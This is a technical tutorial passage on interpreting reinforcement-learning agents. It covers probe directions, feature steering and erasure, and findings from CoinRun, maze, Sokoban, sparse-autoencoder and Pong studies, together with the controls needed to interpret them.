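This code works only for linear heads, which Stable-Baselines3 builds by default for the Nature CNN but not for other extractors. The researcher can check by printing `policy.mlp_extractor`, whose `policy_net` and `value_net` should contain no layers. If they contain layers, the effect of a step depends on the frame. The simplest test is then to pass the saved features through the heads twice, once unchanged and once with $a\,d$ added, and compare the action probabilities. This takes seconds because the extractor does not run again.

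The earlier fitting code standardises the features, so each of the probe's weights also has to be divided by its feature's standard deviation before it applies to $z$. With several classes, only the differences between their weight vectors affect the probe's predictions, so to test moving the key from region 3 to region 7, the researcher would start from $w_7 - w_3$.

In a feed-forward agent with linear heads, if the centred $W_\pi d$ is zero, moving the features along $d$ has no effect on the actions. A large value is weaker evidence that the policy uses the property, because the features may move in a different direction when the property changes.

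### Choosing a direction

A probe's weights show how to compute a property from the features, not how the features respond to that property. The two can differ a lot. Suppose that $s$ is the property, $n$ is something unrelated, both have variance 1 and are independent, and the extractor outputs two features:

$$z_1 = s + n, \qquad z_2 = n .$$

The best probe subtracts feature $z_2$ from feature $z_1$, so its weights are $w = (1, -1)$. But when $s$ rises by 1 and $n$ stays the same, only $z_1$ changes, so the features move along $(1, 0)$. The probe's second weight cancels $n$ and doesn't mean that $z_2$ contains $s$.

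The head test gives wrong results if the researcher uses the probe's weights as the direction. The table shows how much a step of 1 changes one action's score under three possible sets of policy weights.

| Policy weights | What the score depends on | Step along $(1, -1)$ | Step along $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | $n$ only | −1 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | $s + 2n$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(1, -1)$ | $s$ only | 2 | 1 |

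In the top row, the policy does not use the property, but the step along the probe's weights still changes the score. In the middle row, the policy depends on the property, but the same step has no effect.

Haufe and colleagues (2014), who faced this problem with brain scans, gave a correction in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. For a probe with one output, the corrected direction, which they call a pattern, is

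$$d = \frac{C w}{w^\top C w},$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, $C$ has rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, so $Cw = (1, 0)$, $w^\top C w = 1$ and $d = (1, 0)$, as it should be. The scaling is convenient too. Since $w^\top d = 1$, a step of $a$ changes the probe's output by exactly $a$. If the probe predicts the distance to the key in cells, a step of 3 raises the decoded distance by three cells.

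The correction also helps when the features contain two copies of a property. If $z_1 = z_2 = s$, a probe might put all its weight on $z_1$, and a policy that depends only on $z_2$ would not respond to a change along the probe's direction, $(1, 0)$. Every entry of $C$ is 1 in this case, so the corrected direction is $(1, 1)$, which changes both copies.

The pattern for a property can't separate the property from whatever is correlated with it in the data. If the agent flees left whenever an enemy is on its right, the pattern for "enemy on the right" will include the features for moving left. A researcher can get a better direction from a simulator by rendering each frame twice, once with the enemy on the right and once with it on the left, keeping everything else the same, and averaging the difference in $z$ over a few hundred pairs. The size of these differences also shows how large a step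 to take along that direction.

### Steering, erasing and swapping

Most interventions on features take one of three forms. Steering adds $a\,d$ to the features while the agent plays. If $d$ encodes the key's position, the agent should walk towards the position that the edited features encode rather than the key's position on the screen.

Erasure removes the property instead:

$$z' = z - d\,w^\top(z - \mu),$$

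where $\mu$ is the average feature vector. The probe's output is then the same in every frame. In the two-feature example, the edited features are $(n, n)$ and contain no trace of $s$. A common shortcut is to project out the probe's weight vector, without the correction. This leaves both features equal to $s/2 + n$, from which a new linear probe can still predict $s$ with an $R^2$ of 0.2. Elazar and colleagues dealt with such remnants by fitting a new probe after each removal and repeating the process until probes failed. Each round removes more of the features, so they compared the result with removing the same number of random directions.

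Swapping takes feature values from another frame. If frames A and B differ only in where the key is, then

$$z_A' = z_A + d\,w^\top(z_B - z_A)$$

gives A the decoded key position of B. Replacing the whole of $z_A$ with $z_B$ would prove nothing, because the heads would simply output the actions for frame B. In an earlier layer, the researcher can swap a few channels and leave the rest alone.

When the heads are linear, steering at $z$ changes each action score by exactly the amount that the head test predicts. Running episodes with the edited features is still useful because it shows how much the change matters over an episode. In earlier layers, and in agents with a recurrent memory, the head test is not enough to predict the effect, so the researcher has to run the edited network.

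Every intervention needs a control, since a large enough change to the features in almost any direction will disturb an agent. The usual control is a set of random vectors with the same length as the edit. This can be too weak, because a random vector in 512 dimensions mostly points where the features hardly vary in normal play. A stricter control is the direction for another decodable property that shouldn't affect the action, such as the colour of a wall. Predicting a specific change in advance also helps. If the edit moves the key's decoded position to the left, the probability of "left" should rise, whereas general disruption could change the agent's actions in any way.

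Edits can also produce features that no real frame could. After a ReLU, for example, an edit that lowers a feature from 0.2 to −0.3 creates a value that the heads never received in training, but a linear head will still extrapolate from it. Setting negative values to zero fixes this, but it also changes the edit, so the researcher should rerun the probe to check what the edited features now encode. Keeping the probe's output within its range in normal play avoids the worst cases.

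### Correcting what an agent failed to see

In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) edited features to give agents information missing from their observations. They trained the agents with REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm without PPO's clipping. They edited the features in small steps that lower the probe's loss for the desired label. With a linear probe, all these steps are combinations of the probe's weight vectors, so the problem with directions applies here too, but most of their probes had several layers.

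In a traffic task, cars on a grid had to cross a junction without colliding. Each car observed its own position and which of the eight neighbouring cells were occupied. When Tucker and colleagues hid nearby cars from one of two cars, 86 per cent of trials ended without a collision. They then edited that car's features at every step until the probe predicted the true traffic, and the median success rate rose to over 99 per cent.

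The paper reports no random edits for comparison. A random edit might also have raised the score by making the car stop more often, since a car that stops more often for any reason is less likely to collide.

Their other task is harder to pass by accident. On a 5 × 5 grid, a "child" agent that can't move has to tell a "parent" agent where it is so that the parent can reach it, using a communication channel the two developed in training. When the child observed the wrong location, the parent never found it. Editing the child's memory to encode the true location raised the success rate to nearly 80 per cent. The edit changed the child's messages, so the researchers didn't need to understand them. But the child was in the same corner in all these trials, so the result doesn't show that edits would work for every location.

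Tucker and colleagues also measured how many copies of a property the features contain. They split the parent's 128-number hidden state into halves and estimated how much information each half contained about nearby obstacles. Each half contained about 0.7 nats and the whole contained 0.8, so about 0.6 nats were in both. A probe could therefore read the obstacles from one half while the policy used the other.

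To try to fix this, they applied dropout to the probe's input, which forces the probe to spread its weights over all the copies. In the traffic task, dropout rates from 0 to 0.8 made no significant difference, and a rate of 0.9 lowered the success rate to 94 per cent. With the lost child, rates above 0.5 helped, but small rates seemed to make brief edits less effective.

### Cheese in the mazes of PPO agents

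*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) probes a PPO agent in Procgen's Maze game, where a mouse has to find cheese. The probes distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at one position from 2,000 mazes without cheese. They reached an F1 of at least 99.88 per cent on the main convolutional layers, including the first, so the cheese is easy to detect before the network has computed much.

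The probe on the fully connected layer near the output had an F1 of 68 per cent. With equal numbers of mazes in each class, always answering "cheese" gives 67 per cent, so that probe had learned almost nothing. A probe on the action scores reached an F1 of 81 per cent, and one on the value reached 3 per cent. If the action scores are weighted sums of the fully connected layer's outputs, as in a standard agent, a well-fitted probe on that layer should do at least as well as one on the action scores. Poor fitting may therefore explain the 68 per cent.

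The unusual part of the study is a way to trace a probe back into the network's weights. Its agent replaces each ReLU layer with a bilinear one, in which output channel $k$ is the product of two weighted sums of the input $x$, $y_k = (g_k^\top x)(h_k^\top x)$. Any weighted combination $u$ of the output channels can then be written as

$$u^\top y = x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2,$$

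where the matrix $Q$ depends only on $u$ and the layer's weights, and $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Each $v_i$ is a filter that raises or lowers the combination, depending on the sign of $\lambda_i$. For the main channel combination in the cheese probe, the strongest positive filter responded most at the cheese, and the strongest negative filter suppressed other patterns. That combination accounts for only 30 per cent of the variance in the probe's weights, and reaching 90 per cent takes 16 combinations.

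The study then removes filters and measures how well the agent solves 20 mazes. The agent still solved the mazes with the whole last convolutional layer removed, but it took more steps. Keeping two filters per channel restored its full performance, but this removes nothing, because $Q$ for a single channel comes from two vectors and can have at most two nonzero eigenvalues. None of these ablations removes the direction that the cheese probe found, so they don't show whether the agent uses it.

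Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, changed the features that encode the cheese. They mainly studied one of 15 networks, each with 3.5 million weights, that other researchers had trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. During this network's training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares, which affected what the agent learned to seek (discussed in a later section).

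"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" identifies eleven channels that track the cheese's position. Editing these channels by hand, or combining activations from separate runs of the network, partly controlled where the agent went. This is direct evidence that a PPO policy uses features for the position of an object. Control may have been only partial because the paper finds that the network's goal representations are redundant and distributed, so an edit to eleven channels can leave other copies of the information in place. The agent also has goals that don't depend on the cheese.

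### Plans in Sokoban

Some of the most thorough tests of whether an agent uses what a probe finds come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained with IMPALA, the distributed actor-critic algorithm that the IMPALA network is named after. The algorithm differs from PPO but also trains a policy head and a value head on shared features.

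The agent has three convolutional LSTM layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has the same 8 × 8 layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict two things about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never"

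A probe that uses only a square's own 32 numbers has 160 parameters. Its predictions for the 64 squares together form a route across the board. The F1 for each of the four box directions was between 0.92 and 0.94 when a probe was given a 3 × 3 patch of memory, compared with 0.40 to 0.42 for the same patch of the raw board.

Such a route could be a forecast of the agent's behaviour rather than a plan, as with the probes on OpenAI Five. To test which it was, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector to the start of the long one, and repeated this as the agent moved. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, averaged over five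 probes, with standard deviations.

| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The probe vectors did better than random vectors in all six comparisons, but the control was still necessary because random vectors averaged about 30 per cent in five of them. Their large standard deviations mean that some random vectors worked often and others hardly at all. Any disturbance on the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it. The averages are rough because each test used only five random vectors.

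Edits of intermediate strength worked best. Bush and colleagues attribute the failure of strong edits to their pushing features outside the range the network normally produces. This explanation fits the finding that editing more squares along the long route improved results when the edits were weak but worsened them when the edits were strong.

Another 200 levels tested whether edits could improve the agent's play. In these levels, pushing the box next to the agent onto a nearby target looks like a good move, but it blocks a corridor that the agent has to enter later. The agent solved none of these levels unaided, but it solved most when forced to stand still for a few steps first, which gave the network more time to compute. Adding a single vector that encodes either stepping into the corridor or pushing the box aside also let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. A random disturbance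 is more likely to cause a detour than a complete solution, so the successful edits are good evidence that the agent acts on the decoded routes.

### Where a probe reads well but an edit fails

The layer with the best probe score is not always the best layer to edit. Bush and colleagues also trained a nine-layer version of the agent that runs only once per move. Probes for the boxes' routes were slightly more accurate on layer 8 than on layer 6, but edits to layer 6 changed the routes much more often. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers encode the route but that the network revises it in only one of them.

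In a feed-forward network with 24 residual blocks, edits worked very well in the first block, although probes were more accurate in later ones. Even in the original agent, the outcome depended on which property was edited. In the corridor levels, adding vectors for the agent's route to layer 2 had a strong effect, but adding vectors for the box's route had no more effect than adding random ones.

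A layer can accurately encode a decision that an earlier layer has already computed. Changing this encoding then has little effect, because the information that determines the action reaches the policy's output by another path. The skip connections in residual blocks make this more likely.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a separately trained network of the same three-layer design to find out which of its parts encode the route. Its training closely followed the earlier work that introduced the design, and both used IMPALA. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden states by hand and labelled 59 as "path channels", in which a high value at a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction.

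They then erased the memory of selected channels at each step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current frame. This removes a stored plan without leaving the channels empty. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

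They also compared edits to these channels with edits along probe directions, using 10,000 moves from ordinary levels. An edit succeeded if it made the agent take a chosen alternative action.

| What the edit changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
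| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. The same problem appears in the two-feature example, where one of the probe's weights belongs to a feature that doesn't contain the property. The results support this conclusion for the agent's movement, where the probe did much worse than the channels, but not for the boxes. Editing with the probe clearly had a causal effect on the boxes, since it worked 82.5 per cent of the time, only 3.8 points behind the channels.

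The score of 20.7 per cent is also far below Bush and colleagues' success rates of 90 per cent or more for the agent's route, but the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues edited several squares throughout an episode, in levels designed to have two solutions, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change a single move in ordinary play. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Their test included moves where it was pushing one, and an edit to these channels will seem to fail on those moves even if the agent uses the channels on others.

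Once they knew which channels mattered, they could examine the weights between those channels. Some weights extend a route by one square in the direction of travel, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Others let the stronger of two competing routes suppress the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. A probe alone couldn't have revealed this mechanism, because it predicts the route without showing how the network computes it.

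### Interpreting a failed edit

When an edit has no effect, the policy may not use the property, but other explanations are often just as likely, and most are easy to check.

| Possible reason for the failure | Check |
|---|---|
| Another copy of the property remains | Fit a new probe to the edited features |
| The direction is wrong | Repeat with the corrected direction or with matched frames |
| The edit is too small or too large | Try several sizes within the range seen in play |
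| The layer only records a decision made elsewhere | Repeat the edit in earlier layers |
| The property doesn't affect the best action in these frames | Choose frames where it does |
| Only the value head uses the property | Measure the change in value |

The choice of test frames limits how often an edit can change the action. In the maze game, the key's position should not affect the action once the agent has picked up the key, or in a corridor with only one way forward. If three-quarters of the test frames are like this, even a perfect edit can change the action in at most the remaining quarter.

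A positive control shows whether the method can detect an effect. The researcher can train a second agent with an extra loss that makes it predict the property, as Allchin did with the hidden automata. The researcher then applies the same edit to this agent. If the edit changes its actions as expected but has no effect on the original agent, the method is less likely to be at fault. The control isn't perfect, because the extra loss may have put the property in a direction that is unusually easy to edit.

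To make the strongest case that a policy doesn't use a property, the researcher erases the property from $z$ until new probes do no better than guessing, then lets the agent play levels in which the property matters. If the return stays the same, the agent can do without that information. If the heads are linear, linear probes are enough to check the erasure, because the action scores are weighted sums of $z$.

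A drop in the return is harder to interpret because erasing a property also removes information correlated with it. For example, erasing "enemy on the right" may also remove information about the agent's own movement. Training the probe on matched frames, in which the enemy's side varies independently of everything else, lets the researcher find a direction specific to the enemy.

Successful steering shows that the policy responds when the features move along a direction, but the features might hardly ever move that way in normal play. Swapping values between real frames addresses this, because the size of the edit then comes from the game. If swapping the probed property changes the agent's action from the one that suits frame A to the one that suits frame B, and swapping an irrelevant property doesn't, the researcher can reasonably say that the policy uses the probed property in those frames.

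## Finding features without labels

A labelled probe can find only the properties that someone thought to label. If a PPO agent avoids enemies by reacting to the shadows beneath them, a probe for enemy positions may score well without revealing that the agent relies on the shadows. Other methods find features in the activations first, and researchers then try to interpret them. Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders break activations down into recurring patterns. Consistency probes look for a quantity that obeys a known rule, such as the rule that one player's gain is the other's loss.

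### Object detectors in CoinRun

In 2020, researchers used matrix factorisation to study a PPO agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent must dodge buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far end. The coin is the only reward, so the agent's value estimate is roughly its probability of finishing the level. The agent trained for about 2 billion steps and failed fewer than 1 per cent of levels.

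The policy and value heads share five convolutional layers and two dense layers. The network has no memory and receives a single 64 × 64 colour frame, with the agent's velocity shown in the top left corner as two grey squares. The researchers focused on the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, because they found the other layers much harder to interpret.

They first ran a few thousand frames through the network and arranged the layer's activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each place in each frame and a column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this matrix as a product,

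$$A \approx S P, \qquad S \ge 0,\ P \ge 0 .$$

Each row of $P$ is a pattern, a weighted combination of channels, and $S$ gives the strength of each pattern at each place. Because no entry can be negative, patterns cannot cancel each other out, which makes them easier to interpret as parts of the image.

The researchers named each pattern by looking at the patches of the screen where it was strongest. Some of the 16 patterns in one factorisation had clear names, such as "coin" or "left end of platform", while others were mixtures, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The coin pattern also responded to the velocity square when the agent was running right at full speed.

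A pattern can be strong without affecting the agent's outputs, so the researchers also computed attributions, which divide an output among the activations that produced it. If $a$ is the layer's activations and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, the attribution is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, the difference between the actual value estimate and the estimate with the whole layer set to zero. To explain the policy, the researcher replaces $F$ with the score of one action.

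The integral matters when an output levels off. Suppose the value equals a coin feature until both reach 1, then stays at 1 as the feature rises to 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, which would wrongly suggest that the coin contributes nothing. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole value.

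Factorising the attributions worked better than factorising the activations because it picked out patterns that affect the value. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers stacked the positive and negative parts as separate rows. With four patterns, they found detectors for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right, each close to a single channel.

Coins usually had positive attributions and enemies negative ones, but there were exceptions, which the researchers suggest are due to correlated objects. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, the network could add 1 per cent to the value for each, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. The value would be the same either way, but in the second case the wall would have a negative attribution.

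### Hallucinations and blind agents

The researchers also searched for steps with unusually large positive or negative advantages, which occur when something unexpected happens or the value estimate is wrong. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent when the buzzsaw detector responded to the crouching agent. These errors, which the researchers call hallucinations, each lasted only one step and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

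Attributions also helped explain some failed levels. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network had no memory, so it had no information about the buzzsaw until the buzzsaw reappeared, which was too late.

To test the detectors, the researchers edited the network's weights. For a pattern $v$, they changed the next layer so that it first multiplies the activations at each place by

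$$I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which removes the component along $v$. Since each pattern was nearly a single channel, this was almost the same as switching that channel off. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by the cause of the failure.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
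| Buzzsaw detector removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy detector removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw detector caused many more collisions with buzzsaws but no more with enemies, and removing the enemy detector did the reverse. Each edit is therefore a control for the other, since general disruption would have raised all the failure rates. The researchers had chosen the patterns for their effect on the value estimate, but collisions depend on the agent's actions, so the policy must use these features too.

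The researchers report no measurable side effects, although the number of levels in which the agent collided with right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97 after the second edit. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the increase. Removing the buzzsaw detector caused only about 39 per cent as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit raised this to at most about 50 per cent before other abilities suffered.

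The evidence that this PPO agent uses object features is therefore unusually direct, but it doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the coin. The next section describes a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin.

### Diverse levels and interpretable features

When the researchers trained another agent on only 100 levels, its features were much harder to interpret. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained, and the features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. The researchers proposed that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training levels are diverse enough. They reasoned that an agent trained on few levels can memorise them, so it does not need to learn features that work on other levels.

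To test this diversity hypothesis, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then separately judged what share of each agent's features was interpretable. The table shows averages of the published results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
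| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Features became easier to interpret over the same range of training-level counts in which agents became good at new levels. But the ratings are subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53 per cent of features interpretable and the other 9 per cent. The researchers could also partly guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value estimate, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

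If the hypothesis is correct, a failure to find recognisable patterns in an agent trained on a few fixed levels may be due more to its training than to the method.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Factorisation into a handful of patterns can't separate properties that share the same features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more properties than it has features, provided few of those properties are present at once. Each property then has its own direction, and the directions overlap.

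For example, two features can represent a key, an enemy and a door as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the key is present, the projection of the features onto the key's arrow is 1, and the projections onto the other two are −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which identifies the key. If the key and the enemy are both present, their arrows add up to one that points directly away from the door's. The projections onto the key's and enemy's arrows are then only 0.5 each, so the code reconstructs a feature vector half as long as the original.

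A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such directions from data. Its encoder turns a feature vector $z$ into a longer code $s$, and its decoder reconstructs $z$ from the code:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc} z + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat z = W_{dec}\, s + b_{dec} .$$

The entries of $s$ are its latents, and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are their directions. Training minimises

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j s_j .$$

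The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most latents at zero. The columns of $W_{dec}$ need a limit on their length, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every latent and double every column, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. A top-k autoencoder instead drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

### Autoencoders on game-playing agents

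Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to a few small game-playing agents. Of the three discussed here, only the first trained with PPO.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town on Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order and then a gem. Its PPO agent has five convolutional layers, like the CoinRun agent, and trained for about 800 million steps. The same channel responded to every key and to the gem, at a different level for each, so the channels did not specialise in particular objects.

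Superposition could have explained this, with the objects having separate directions within shared channels. The thesis therefore trained five autoencoders on each of two layers, with four times as many latents as channels. It then fixed one latent at a chosen value at one place in the maze. If the autoencoders had separated the objects, each latent should have drawn the agent to one kind of object. Instead, a single latent could redirect the agent to different objects at different values, as the channels did. Most of these values were above the 99.9th percentile of normal play, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary behaviour.

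The thesis concludes that the network really does encode its target in shared channels. But the autoencoders may have just copied the channels. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, and four latents per channel are enough to give each channel one latent for its positive values and one for its negative values. Knowing how many latents were active at once would help to rule this out, but the summary doesn't include that number. A labelled linear probe on one of the same layers identified the current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy, so a property can be easy to decode even when no single latent corresponds to it.

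*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which it sorts shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape, and the two rules never assign a shape to the same bucket. The agent can therefore try a move under one rule and switch to the other if the game rejects the move. The agent is a six-layer transformer that was trained first on scripted examples and then with A2C.

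Tan and colleagues added a term to the autoencoder's loss:

$$\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j s_j + \alpha\, \lVert G(s) - \ell \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the agent's action scores, $G$ is a linear layer that predicts them from the code, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The term encourages the latents to keep information that affects the agent's choice.

For each shape and bucket, Tan and colleagues grouped all the latents that were right at least 80 per cent of the time when active. They then computed each group's recall and precision, counting the group as active whenever at least one of its latents was.

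| Concept | Recall | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Chosen bucket | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive than it looks. If the agent chooses the four buckets equally often, a group with these scores is active in about 49 per cent of decisions, although the agent chooses its bucket in only 25 per cent. The bucket is also part of the action that the extra loss term trains the latents to predict. Training an autoencoder without that term would show how much the result depends on it.

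Individual latents were more informative. One was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. This latent may encode a hypothesis about the rule that the agent is testing before it has any feedback, or it may encode only the move, since either could produce this pattern.

### Dead latents in Ms. Pac-Man

A dead latent is one that is never active on a large sample of inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained a top-k autoencoder on the last hidden layer of a small Ms. Pac-Man agent. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action, not a PPO agent. The autoencoder had 2,048 latents for 512 features and kept 50 active at a time. About 80 per cent of the latents were dead over 1,000 games.

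Because 50 latents are active in each frame, the live latents are active more often when others are dead. With about 410 live latents, the average one is active in 12 per cent of frames. DuPlessie considers latents that are active more than 10 per cent of the time unlikely to be interpretable.

Some live latents had a clear meaning. One was active in about 1 per cent of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it discouraged turning back. Another was active when the player was losing its last life. DuPlessie argues that the agent had learned a concept with no benefit for training, because it can no longer affect the score at that point. But recognising that moment does reduce a DQN's training error, because the network has to predict future reward, which drops to zero when the game ends. The death animation is also distinctive enough that an untrained network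 might respond to it.

DuPlessie's *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) compares 24 such agents. Autoencoders trained on the best agents consistently had about 400 to 550 live latents, and DuPlessie suggests that this may be the number of features the game requires. That range also includes 512, the number of features in the layer, so the autoencoders may have found roughly one latent per feature and little or no superposition. The published version, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026), presents the count as a predictor of how well an agent plays, though the relation in the 2025 results was moderate ($R^2 = 0.33$).

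### Random baselines and unreliable scores

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mostly the common ones, while explaining 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, top-k, recovered 43 per cent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the network's own features. In a game, the rare events that an autoencoder misses may matter most, such as an enemy appearing in 2 per cent of frames.

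Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on language models with part of each autoencoder held at or near random values. One version fixed the decoder's directions completely. Another, the "soft-frozen" version, let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. When short descriptions were used to predict when latents were active, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The two did equally well at targeted edits of the model's answers.

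The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that started at right angles to it. Completely fixed directions did worse on edits (0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74) and explained 58 per cent of the variance instead of 85. But they matched the trained autoencoder when a probe used only the best latent for a concept, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

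Benchmark scores for sparse autoencoders can also mislead. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders on language models. Two of them, which remove latents and measure the effect on labelled probes, fell during training at some settings, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. When Chanin compared similar autoencoders, several measures gave a different winner for each of three training seeds. The most reliable measure used labelled probes on a few latents, with 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

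The exact figures may not hold for PPO agents, whose networks are much smaller, but the controls are easy to copy. A researcher can train several autoencoders from different seeds, one with fixed random directions, and one on the features of a random encoder. None of the three studies of game-playing agents reports a comparison with random directions or an untrained agent.

### Looking for a value estimate without labels

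A consistency probe looks for one particular quantity. In an informal report on an early-stage project, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried to find the value estimate inside PPO agents for two-player Pong. They adapted Contrast-Consistent Search, which tests whether a language model represents a statement as true. The method relies on the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

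In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss. If a moment in the game is worth 0.3 to one player, it should be worth −0.3 to the other. Dumas and colleagues recorded the same moments from both players' points of view, passed both observations through the network, and trained a probe to give opposite answers. A probe that always outputs zero also satisfies this rule, so they added a term that penalises uninformative answers. For a probe $q$ with outputs between −1 and 1, a simple loss with both parts is

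$$\big(q(o) + q(o')\big)^2 - \lambda\,\big(q(o) - q(o')\big)^2 ,$$

where $o$ and $o'$ are the two views and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. The loss needs no rewards or value labels.

Many other quantities satisfy the same rule. Suppose a probe outputs 1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 when it is on the opponent's. Its two outputs are always opposite and as large as possible, so it reaches the lowest possible loss. Correct value estimates of 0.3 and −0.3 would have a higher loss. Reversing the probe's sign also leaves the loss unchanged, so a low loss doesn't show which sign means winning.

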